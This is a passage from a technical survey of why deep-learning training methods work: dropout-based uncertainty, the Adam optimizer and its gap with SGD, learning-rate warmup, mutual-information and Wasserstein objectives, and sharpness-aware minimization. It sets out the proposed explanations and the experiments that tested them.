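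On data from a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The spread also fell, as it should with more data. But with weights and activations unchanged, the lower rates would cut the variance of a linear predictor only by a factor of between 1.5 and 4, while a thousand times more data should cut a posterior variance by a factor of about a thousand.

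In a large network for labelling road scenes, learned dropout rates improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, with almost no change in accuracy. However, a rate that scores better on the variational objective can give worse predictions, as a rate of 0.5 did compared with no dropout in one setting in *Deep Insights*. For a form of dropout with normally distributed noise, *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests tuning the rate on held-out data instead.

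Both remedies give up the original promise of getting uncertainty estimates from existing networks with no extra work. Foong and colleagues' theorem for networks with one hidden layer also holds at any dropout rate. A rate that suits held-out data may not suit unfamiliar inputs, because held-out data usually resemble the training data.

### Useful rankings and better rivals

Many applications don't need a true posterior, only a score that tends to be higher when the model is wrong. Weiss and Tonella describe a supervisor that rejects any input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, after which a car might pull over or a person might make the decision. Another use is active learning, in which people label the examples the model is least sure of. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that Monte Carlo dropout scores fell in a narrow range but might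 still be good enough for picking the highest-scoring examples. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Strayer, 2017) summarises a use in medical diagnosis.

A measured correlation between the spread of predictions and their error justifies this use of dropout without a Bayesian argument, but the correlation has to be measured again for each new kind of problem. *Rapid Risk Minimization with Bayesian Models Through Deep Learning Approximation* (2021) notes that earlier work found such a correlation for models with a single output, and leaves open whether an average over many outputs works as well.

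Deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained separately from different random starting weights, are a strong rival to Monte Carlo dropout in performance. Weiss and Tonella cite studies in which ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates, though they require training several networks. One reason may be that dropout's subnetworks are too alike. *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu, 2019) links poor calibration to correlation between the sampled networks, and uses structured forms of dropout to make them more diverse. Djupskås and colleagues likewise found that pooling networks with different starting weights gave a pattern closer to that of the Bayesian models, and closer still without dropout.

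Ensembles can also fail. Osband and colleagues trained one on 11 points, ten with the value 0 and the last with the value 5. Its members made almost identical predictions everywhere, including far from the data. To fix this, they added a different fixed random network to each member, so that the predictions differ wherever training has not made them match.

### Two uses of one technique

Researchers can test whether dropout works as a regularizer without knowing why it works, by training a network with and without it and comparing accuracy on test images. Gal and Ghahramani also used their Bayesian interpretation to explain why dropout reduces overfitting, but the test accuracy stays the same even if that explanation is wrong.

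Dropout as an uncertainty measure matters most for inputs unlike any in the training data. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods by research institutes and companies including Bosch, Volkswagen and BMW, covers Monte Carlo dropout among techniques for systems such as self-driving cars. It notes that training data cannot realistically cover every situation, which is why such systems need a warning signal. A developer can check how often test outcomes fall within the predicted range, but a good result on familiar roads doesn't show that the range will widen on an unfamiliar one.

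The Bayesian argument seemed to fill this gap, because a posterior with a suitable prior is wide wherever data are missing, including in situations nobody has tested. If the dropout spread does not behave like a posterior, a narrow spread on a new kind of input gives little reason for confidence. The method is still used, and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) teaches it with a warning that it can fail far from the training data. Djupskås and colleagues advise against reading the spread as epistemic uncertainty without empirical validation, but validation covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody thought to collect.

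## Adam and the idea of adaptive step sizes

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) changed only the optimizer, whereas batch normalization and dropout change the network during training. Most large language models now train with Adam or with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam usually beats SGD on these models by a wide margin, and researchers still disagree about why.

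### Two update rules

SGD with momentum steps against a fading sum of past gradients instead of the current gradient alone:

*m*ₜ = *βm*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *αm*ₜ

Here *θ* is a parameter, *g* is its gradient on the current batch, *α* is the learning rate, and *β* is a number such as 0.9. Successive gradients build up when they have the same sign and cancel out when their signs alternate. A parameter whose gradients are ten times larger than another's still moves ten times as far.

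Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

*m*ₜ = *β*₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = *β*₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*₂)*g*ₜ²

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing *m*ₜ by 1 − *β*₁ᵗ and *v*ₜ by 1 − *β*₂ᵗ corrects for this and gives *m̂*ₜ and *v̂*ₜ. The update is then

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *α* *m̂*ₜ / (√*v̂*ₜ + *ε*)

Kingma and Ba recommended *α* = 0.001, *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.999, with a tiny *ε* to prevent division by zero. The table shows the first-step calculation for two parameters with very different gradients.

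| | Gradient 0.001 | Gradient 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *m̂* | 0.001 | 10 |
| *v̂* | 0.000001 | 100 |
| *m̂*/√*v̂* | 1 | 1 |
| Distance moved by Adam | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Distance moved by SGD at the same learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

SGD moves the second parameter 10,000 times as far as the first. Adam moves both by the same amount.

### The claims of 2014

Kingma and Ba supported Adam with a convergence theorem for convex losses. They also connected it to curvature, the rate at which slopes change, by describing *v̂* as an approximation to part of the Fisher information matrix. They presented Adam as giving each parameter its own learning rate and combining the older optimizers AdaGrad, which does well when most gradients are zero, and RMSProp, which copes with an objective that changes over time.

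"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" reports experiments that give some support to the idea of a separate learning rate for each parameter. One trained a linear model on film reviews, recording which of 10,000 words each review contained, so most features were zero. Adam learned as fast as AdaGrad on this task and faster than SGD with momentum. On handwritten digits, a similar model learned about equally fast with Adam and with SGD with momentum. This pattern would be expected if adaptive steps help with rare features, but the experiments compared whole algorithms, which differ in more than one way.

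### A theorem with a counterexample

The theorem concerns regret, the total loss that Adam incurs over *T* steps minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters:

*R*(*T*) = Σₜ *f*ₜ(*θ*ₜ) − min Σₜ *f*ₜ(*θ*)

Each *f*ₜ is the loss on one batch. Kingma and Ba claimed that regret grows no faster than √*T*, so that the average regret per step falls to zero.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found a mistake in the proof and a simple problem on which Adam fails. A single parameter can take values between −1 and 1. Its gradient is *C* at every third step and −1 at the other two, with *C* above 2. If *C* = 3, the three gradients add up to 1, so the best value is −1. Reddi and colleagues set *β*₁ to 0 and *β*₂ to 1/(1 + *C*²), which is 0.1 here. Once *v* has settled into its cycle, Adam moves as follows:

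| Gradient | *v* | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05*α* |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76*α* |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97*α* |

The three steps add up to +0.68*α*, so the parameter drifts to +1, the worst allowed value. The large gradient raises *v* at the step where it should have the most influence, and most of that increase has faded by the next step.

Adam's convergence proof assumed that the effective learning rate, *α*/√*v*, never rises. This is true of SGD and AdaGrad, but Adam's *v* falls when recent gradients are smaller than earlier ones, so its rate can rise. Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest *v* so far. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) then found that AMSGrad's proof treated unequal hyperparameters as equal, as Adam's proof had. The paper also corrected AMSGrad's proof.

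A *β*₂ of 0.1 is far from the values people use. With 0.999 in the same problem, *v* stays close to 3.67, and the three steps add up to 0.52*α* in the right direction. Reddi and colleagues have a counterexample for every fixed pair of settings with *β*₁ below √*β*₂, including the defaults, but the problem changes with the pair. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the failure to all fixed settings, using gradients no larger than 3. The average regret in their example is 2(*C* − 2)/3, and some settings require *C* to be only just above 2, so the failure can be very mild.

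In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the order by fixing the problem before choosing the settings, as people do in practice. They proved that unmodified Adam converges if *β*₁ is below √*β*₂ and *β*₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. Smaller batches require a higher threshold. Adam only gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, unless every batch's gradient is zero at the same point. They also tried 2,500 combinations of the two settings on image classification. Training error was low for nearly every *β*₁ when *β*₂ was large, and about 1.4 times higher in a region where both were small.

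The flawed proof did little practical harm. Adam remains more popular than AMSGrad, and the Adam paper won a test-of-time award in 2025. Even a correct proof would not have explained Adam's success on neural networks, because the theorem did not cover their non-convex losses and SGD has the same kind of guarantee.

### Squared gradients and curvature

A step that suits a gently curved direction can be far too long for a sharply curved one. Newton's method deals with this by dividing the slope by the curvature, but calculating the curvature takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters. If *v* measured curvature, Adam could make a similar correction with much less computation.

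For a model that predicts probabilities, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix holds the average squared gradient of the log-probability of outputs sampled from the model's own predictions. With the usual losses, the Fisher matrix approximates the curvature well when the model fits the data well. Adam's *v*, however, uses gradients computed from the actual training labels. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows how much this substitution can matter.

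Suppose a model predicts *wx*, the loss is half the squared error, and *x* = 2. The curvature with respect to *w* is *x*² = 4 for every value of *w*, and the Fisher information is also 4. The gradient is twice the error, so when the error falls from 3 to 0.1, the squared gradient falls 900-fold, from 36 to 0.04, while the curvature stays the same.

The two versions of the Fisher matrix agree at the minimum if the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data for its size. Large networks rarely meet these conditions. They can fit their training examples almost perfectly, and the squared gradients are then close to zero even though the curvature generally isn't. On one small regression dataset, updates from the version based on labels pointed almost opposite to those from the true Fisher matrix, though they worked well on another.

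Those experiments used the full matrix, whereas Adam keeps a separate running estimate for each parameter and takes its square root. Kingma and Ba had described the square root as a more conservative adaptation, but it takes Adam further from Newton's method. The curvature explanation therefore doesn't hold in general, though squared gradients and curvature may still rise and fall together in particular networks.

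### Adam as sign descent

Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, offer a reading that needs no curvature. Ignoring *ε* and the correction for starting at zero, they rewrite the update direction as

*m*/√*v* = sign(*m*) × 1/√(1 + *η*²), where *η*² = (*v* − *m*²)/*m*²

Since *m* estimates the average gradient and *v* the average squared gradient, *v* − *m*² estimates the variance of the gradient between batches. Dividing this variance by the squared average gives *η*², and the size of the gradient cancels out of the ratio. If every batch gives the same gradient, *η* is 0 and the parameter moves by *α*. If the standard deviation equals the average, it moves by 0.71*α*, and if the standard deviation is three times the average, it moves by 0.32*α*.

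Sign descent moves every parameter by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient. Adam is sign descent with shorter steps where the sign is uncertain. Balles and Hennig calculate that, for normally distributed noise, the best multiplier for a noisy sign is twice the probability that the sign is right, minus 1. This gives 0.68 and 0.26 in the two noisy cases above, close to what Adam does.

Adam does compute a separate learning rate for each parameter, as Kingma and Ba said. But when there is no noise, that rate just makes all the steps equally long, so it is "suited to the parameter" only in an unusual sense. Kingma and Ba had noticed the pieces of this explanation themselves. They pointed out that rescaling the gradients leaves the step unchanged, and they called *m̂*/√*v̂* a signal-to-noise ratio. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) develops the same idea, deriving Adam from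 running estimates of the gradient's mean and variance.

Moving every parameter by the same amount, as sign descent does, doesn't always help. Balles and Hennig compared sign descent with SGD on test problems with 100 parameters. Sign descent was clearly better when curvature differed greatly between directions and each direction corresponded to a single parameter, but the advantage disappeared when they rotated the problem so that each direction mixed many parameters. When curvature was fairly even and there was no noise, SGD was far better.

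### Heavy-tailed noise

Well-tuned SGD often matches or beats Adam on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, but transformers trained on text seemed to need Adam. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) attributed this difference to gradient noise. They compared BERT, a transformer, with ResNet50, a convolutional network, by measuring how far each batch's gradient was from the gradient over all the data. These distances clustered around their average for ResNet50 but were heavy-tailed for BERT, meaning that a few were extremely large. BERT's estimated variance had still not stabilized after nearly ten million samples.

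A single batch with a very large gradient can throw SGD badly off course. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SGD can fail to converge if the noise has infinite variance, and that clipping, which cuts long gradients down to a maximum length, restores convergence at the best possible rate. In BERT training, clipping the whole gradient helped SGD, but it still did worse than Adam. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately, with limits based on recent gradients, did better than Adam.

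The substitution test succeeded, but its success had two possible explanations. Clipping each parameter separately protects against extreme noise, and it also makes the steps more equal in size, as sign descent does.

In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether Adam outperforms SGD because it resists gradient noise. They removed the noise by computing gradients on nearly the whole dataset, in two image tasks and three language tasks, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Adam's lead stayed the same or grew, though it should have shrunk if it came from resisting noise. Larger batches hardly improved SGD's progress per step but improved Adam's considerably.

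Kunstner, Chen and colleagues then replaced Adam with sign descent plus momentum. With small batches, this did worse than any other method they tried. When each step used the whole dataset, it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, and on some problems it beat Adam. Rescaling the entire gradient to a fixed length helped less, so the relative sizes of the steps across parameters matter as well as the overall step length. The models were small and the comparison used training loss, but the result is hard to explain if noise is the main reason Adam outperforms SGD.

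### Rare words and uneven curvature

Sign descent describes what Adam does but doesn't explain why transformers benefit from it. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the cause lies in the data. A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. A rare word contributes little to the average gradient, so SGD learns it slowly, but Adam moves parameters with small gradients about as far as those with large ones. In the paper's experiments, Adam's advantage over SGD appeared when classes were imbalanced, including image classes, and vanished when they were balanced.

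The same year, Yushun Zhang and colleagues proposed an architectural cause, which *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) also sets out. They divided each network's parameters into blocks, roughly one per layer or part of a layer, and compared the range of curvatures within each block. The ranges were similar across the blocks of convolutional networks but differed widely across those of transformers. When blocks differ this much, a learning rate low enough for the most sharply curved block is too low for the flattest. SGD performed about as well as Adam on problems with similar blocks and worse on the others. A proof for exactly quadratic losses also shows that Adam's scaling helps with uneven blocks.

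### Batch size

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for settings in which SGD trains language models well. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. SGD with high momentum and clipping matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences but was far behind at 1,024. With small batches and long training, SGD beat Adam on a model with a billion parameters.

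Neither 2024 explanation easily accounts for this. Rare words were about as rare in the small batches as in the large ones, yet SGD had no special trouble with them when batches were small. Uneven curvature is a property of the network and data, so by itself it doesn't predict that the gap depends on batch size. In a quadratic model, uneven curvature widened the gap, but Adam gained from larger batches with or without it.

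Srećković and colleagues use the theory of sign descent to explain the effect of batch size. Averaging over a larger batch makes the sign of each gradient more reliable, so sign descent makes more progress per step, in proportion to the square root of the batch size until the signs are nearly always right. If a parameter's average gradient is a hundredth of the standard deviation of its gradient across single examples, the average step under sign descent is about 0.06 of its maximum with a batch of 64 and 0.25 with a batch of 1,024. For the same amount of data, the larger batch allows only a sixteenth as many steps. At fixed learning rates, sign descent makes up for a factor of four of that reduction because its average step is larger. SGD makes up for none of it, because its average step doesn't depend on batch size.

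In another large-batch experiment, each update took its direction from one optimizer and its length from the other. Adam's direction with SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while SGD's direction with Adam's length performed about as badly as SGD. Adam's advantage at this batch size therefore comes from how it divides a step among the parameters, which fits the sign-descent explanation well.

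### Testing the explanations together

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested the competing explanations on text, images, human DNA and molecules, with transformers and older architectures. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for both Adam and SGD, then compared training loss.

They first tested whether Adam's lead over SGD on text depends on softmax attention, the part of a transformer that turns scores into weights for combining information from different positions. In a 50-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of text, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. When they replaced attention with gated convolutions, which combine only nearby positions in each layer, SGD's loss was about 10% higher. Adam's lead on text therefore doesn't require softmax attention.

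Adam's advantage over SGD doesn't require rare words either. The researchers trained a transformer on the human genome with a vocabulary of five symbols: the four bases, in nearly equal proportions, and a marker for unread positions. SGD's loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. It was about 20% higher in a task of predicting a numerical property of molecules, which has no classes and therefore no rare ones. Imbalance also wasn't enough to produce a large gap. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues had found a clear lead for Adam on an imbalanced set of images, but using a more modern image transformer with gradient clipping reduced that lead by about 93%.

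The evidence on differences between a transformer's parts was more mixed. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained the text model with SGD but used Adam for selected layers. Using Adam for only the output layer removed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. The figure was 33% for only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into activations, and about 11% for only the normalization layers. Using Adam for all three removed nearly 90%. But an image transformer, which also has dissimilar parts, reached a loss about 12% lower with SGD than with Adam at a batch size of 256.

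They also changed one image classifier into another step by step, keeping the data and the batch size of 1,024 fixed. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Network | Loss with Adam | Loss with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| Layer normalization replaces batch normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 |
| GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, replaces the ReLU | 6.275 | 6.306 |
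| Each filter handles one channel of activations | 6.071 | 6.791 |
| ConvNeXt, a classifier with all these features and others | 5.955 | 6.880 |

In this series, Adam's eventual lead came mostly from architectural changes that made SGD worse. SGD starts 13% ahead of Adam and ends more than 15% behind, because its loss rises by more than a quarter while Adam's hardly changes. The original network trained with SGD has the lowest loss in the table.

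Many of these results depend on batch size. With the amount of training data fixed, SGD generally did better with small batches and Adam with large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on the data and the architecture. It was largest for images, which helps explain SGD's good reputation on image tasks. However, Adam did better at every batch size on the genome data, and SGD did better at every batch size with ResNet50 on images, even at 65,536. The small-batch results also make SGD look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers gave *β*₁ and *β*₂ the same value to limit the search. Tuning them separately improved Adam at batch sizes near 1.

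Zhang, Islamov and colleagues account for these patterns with a theory that compares sign descent with SGD on gradients rescaled to a fixed length. In the theory, which method leads depends on the noise, the batch size and the ratio of two measures of the loss's curvature. The theory allows a crossover or a permanent lead for either method, so its agreement with the experiments is weak evidence for it. Measuring the ratio in each network and then predicting the winner would be a much harder test.

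No single factor explains when Adam wins and by how much. Adam can win without gradient noise, softmax attention or rare words, and it can lose on a transformer. Even batch size determines the outcome only in combination with the data and the architecture.

The training objective may matter too. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that SGD matched or beat AdamW in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. The result held across several models and subject areas, although SGD changed fewer than 0.02% of the parameters. These models are pretrained transformers, so the transformer architecture alone does not make Adam necessary at every stage of training.

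### Learning-rate warmup

Training with Adam often begins with warmup, which raises the learning rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps. Heilman and Mohanty cite 10,000 steps for BERT and 2,000 for the language model Llama 2. *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) argued that warmup is needed because *v* contains few squared gradients early in training, so 1/√*v* varies greatly and the steps for some parameters are far too large. When the researchers let *v* accumulate for 2,000 steps before changing any parameters, Adam trained well without warmup. They also proposed RAdam, a version of Adam that corrects for the variance with a formula.

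Ma and Yarats replied in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization* that the size of the whole update matters more than the variance of one part of it. Because *m* and *v* come from the same gradients, their early fluctuations largely cancel. At the first step *m̂*/√*v̂* is always 1 or −1, as in the example of 0.001 and 10, so every parameter takes a full-length step at once. Later, gradients of opposite sign partly cancel in *m*. With *β*₁ = 0.9 and gradients that were pure noise, the typical size of the ratio would settle at √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23. The first step would then be about four times longer than later ones, and warmup compensates for this.

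Ma and Yarats found that raising the learning rate steadily over the first 2/(1 − *β*₂) steps (2,000 with the default setting) worked about as well as RAdam. This shows that RAdam's variance correction added little to what a slow start already provided, though it doesn't show which explanation is right.

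## Mutual information, Wasserstein distance and flat minima

Internal covariate shift and co-adaptation were hard to test partly because their proponents never defined them exactly. Researchers credited mutual information and Wasserstein distance each with the success of a popular training method. Both have exact definitions that predate deep learning, which made these claims easier to refute. Flatness of the loss has several competing definitions, and researchers still argue about it.

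### Information shared between two views

Representation learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers that later tasks can use. Many methods do this without labels by taking two views of each input, such as the top and bottom halves of an image, and training encoders so that the representation of one view helps to identify the other. The stated explanation is that training makes the representations useful by raising the mutual information between them.

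Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = E[log *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Suppose two fair coins always land the same way up. Each matching pair has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent coins, so the ratio is 2 and the mutual information is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. For independent coins it is 0. Writing 7 for heads and −3 for tails doesn't change the mutual information, because the formula uses only probabilities. Smooth invertible transformations, which can be undone exactly, also leave it unchanged.

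Mutual information is very hard to estimate for images, so these methods train on a bound instead. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the best-known one, InfoNCE, and stated that minimizing its loss maximizes a lower bound on mutual information. For a batch of *K* pairs of views, a function called the critic scores the first view in each pair against all *K* second views, and the loss is low when the true partner scores highest. The bound cannot exceed log *K*, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

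In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) trained encoders on the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits, then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. The same kind of classifier reached about 85% accuracy on raw pixels. The encoders were invertible by design, so the true mutual information stayed constant whatever their parameters. The InfoNCE estimate and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training, so an increase in true mutual information cannot explain the improvement.

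They then trained the same kind of invertible encoder to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. Accuracy fell below the level for raw pixels, although mutual information was still at its maximum. Similarly, PNG compression preserves everything in an image, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed bits.

Better estimates did not help either. A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound, and with a second estimator the most flexible of three critics did. But its representations were barely better than raw pixels, while the simplest critic produced clearly better ones. The encoder's design also mattered. When Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder and a plain one to the same estimated value, the convolutional encoder's representations were clearly better, though both designs reached about 94% when trained with labels.

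Tschannen and colleagues offer another explanation, which starts from rewriting the InfoNCE bound as

log *K* − E[log(1 + Σ_{*j*≠*i*} exp(*f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)))]

where *f* is the critic's score. The bound rises when true pairs score higher than false ones. With a simple critic, this is essentially a loss from metric learning, which trains networks to place related items close together and unrelated items far apart. A simple critic is then a sensible choice, since it amounts to a simple measure of similarity between representations. The choice of false pairs should matter too. InfoNCE is a valid bound only if the false pairs are independent draws, yet in earlier work on speech, false pairs from the same speaker worked better than properly drawn ones.

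The paper concludes that maximizing mutual information is "possibly" a good objective, "but it is clearly not sufficient." The explanation is incomplete rather than simply wrong. An encoder that discarded everything about the digit would be useless, so some information has to survive, but the amount does not separate good representations from bad ones. The experiments used one small dataset, but the argument from invertibility applies to any data.

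*InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) took up their doubt that InfoNCE, which works, can be justified as a loose bound on mutual information, which doesn't work as an objective. It derived InfoNCE from a probabilistic model instead. *Efficiency for Free* (2024) still uses the old account, arguing that maximizing mutual information leads an encoder, under suitable conditions, to give different inputs different representations. But the invertible encoders of 2019 had this property from the start, and some of them did worse than raw pixels.

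### A distance between real and generated images

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images and is trained to fool a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. If the discriminator were always optimal, the original GAN would minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The Wasserstein GAN of 2017 was meant to minimize the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Huang and Yu used the same measure, under the name earth mover's distance, for internal covariate shift.

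Suppose the real data always equal 0 and the generator always produces *θ*. The Wasserstein distance is |*θ*|, so it falls from 5 to 1 as *θ* does. The two distributions do not overlap unless *θ* is 0, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every other *θ* and provides no gradient for moving *θ* from 5 to 1.

The discriminator enters through a second formula for the same distance:

*W*(*P*, *Q*) = max [E_*P* *f*(*x*) − E_*Q* *f*(*x*)]

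The maximum is over all functions *f* with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the example with *θ* = 5, the function *f*(*x*) = −*x* gives 0 − (−5) = 5. A Wasserstein GAN trains its discriminator to act as *f*. The popular version WGAN-GP adds a penalty that keeps the length of the discriminator's gradient near 1.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, calculated the exact Wasserstein distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, which was 41.21. They then trained a WGAN-GP discriminator on the two sets for 300,000 steps. After correction for the discriminator's slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the exact value. Estimating the distance is harder in real training, where the discriminator typically gets ten steps or fewer before the generator changes.

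An estimate of the Wasserstein distance that was always ten times too small would still push the generator in the right direction. But when Stanczuk and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on pictures of faces, its loss did not fall as the faces improved, which suggests that the loss was not tracking the distance.

A substitution test used another method, the *c*-transform, which estimated the distance between each batch of generated faces and a batch of real ones very accurately. The resulting faces were blurry, while those from WGAN-GP looked realistic. Replacing the discriminator with a direct calculation of a closely related distance also produced blurry faces.

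Part of the problem is that training compares batches. On average, two batches of real faces are farther apart than a batch of real faces and a batch of identical copies of the average face. A perfect generator would therefore have a higher loss than one that always drew the average face. Larger batches are not a realistic remedy. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolate that, even for a simple distribution in 20 dimensions, reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples. They also blame the pixel-by-pixel comparison of images, which can give a large distance between two photographs of the same person in different light.

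None of these experiments trained a generator on the true distance between whole distributions of images, so they do not show that the true distance would be a bad objective. One variant with much less sampling error also produced blurry faces, but it reduced the error by moving away from the Wasserstein distance.

It is fair to call the theory wrong for WGAN-GP as people train it, because the discriminator estimates the distance poorly and better estimates between batches made the images worse. The theory still led to a useful constraint, a limit on the discriminator's Lipschitz constant. On a simple task, this limit also improved the original GAN, whose theory gives no reason for it. Some of the benefit may have come from tuning, since Stanczuk and colleagues cite a large 2017 comparison in which well-tuned original GANs performed about as well as WGAN-GP.

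### Flat minima and sharpness-aware minimization

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little, and sharp if it rises steeply. The conjecture that networks in flat minima generalize better to new data goes back to the 1990s. The intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum. Flatness differs from the smoothness credited to batch normalization, which concerns the loss throughout training.

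Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the conjecture into a training method, SAM. They define sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a distance *ρ* of the current parameters *w*. Each step first moves uphill by *ρ*, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters:

*ε* = *ρ* ∇*L*(*w*) / ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖

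*w*_new = *w* − *η* ∇*L*(*w* + *ε*)

If two parameters have slopes of 3 and 4, the gradient has length 5, so with *ρ* = 0.05 the uphill move changes them by 0.03 and 0.04. Every SAM step needs two gradient calculations, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. SAM still reduced the error of one image classifier from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

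SAM's update leaves out part of the exact gradient of its objective. When Foret and colleagues restored that part, results got worse, an early sign that minimizing sharpness more accurately does not necessarily help.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had already shown in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the usual definitions of flatness have a problem: any minimum of a ReLU network can be made as sharp as one likes without affecting generalization. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the sharpness but leaves every prediction the same. For example, suppose a network has two layers, each with a single weight of 1. An input of 1 gives an output of 1, and raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output to 1.01. If the weights are instead 0.01 and 100, the output is still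 1, but raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output to 2, and the loss is 10,000 times more sharply curved in that weight.

This shows that sharpness, defined this way, does not determine generalization, but it does not show that ordinary training produces such lopsided weights. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls counterexamples of this kind pathological and cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures in which sharpness predicted generalization best. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested measures that rescaling doesn't affect on transformers and convolutional networks, and found that in several cases sharper minima consistently did better on data unlike the training data.

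### One perturbation or many

The theory behind SAM concerns the loss on the whole training set, but in practice SAM computes a separate uphill perturbation of the weights for each small batch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested whether this matters by varying only the perturbation and always updating the weights on batches of 128. Random perturbations helped marginally, and one worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, the version closest to the theory, brought no substantial improvement. Only separate perturbations for groups of 128 examples improved results substantially.

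Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found flatter minima that generalized worse. SAM with batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, even when they measured sharpness over groups of 128, but its error on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17%. When the two methods used the same batch size, the flatter minimum did generalize better. They call the existing explanation "incomplete", which fits these mixed results.

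Researchers still disagree about why small groups help. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) attributes the effect to gradient noise, which penalizes variance more strongly as the groups get smaller. *VASSO* (2025) rejects this explanation because a variant of SAM with equally noisy perturbations generalized differently.

### When the flattest networks memorize

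In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a task simple enough to prove results about. Each input is a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer networks on 100 examples of 30 numbers each, using SAM with a separate perturbation for each example.

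| Network | Do all the flattest minima generalize? | Do networks trained with SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

The middle column comes from proofs, and the one for batch normalization assumes a specially structured training set. The last column comes from experiments.

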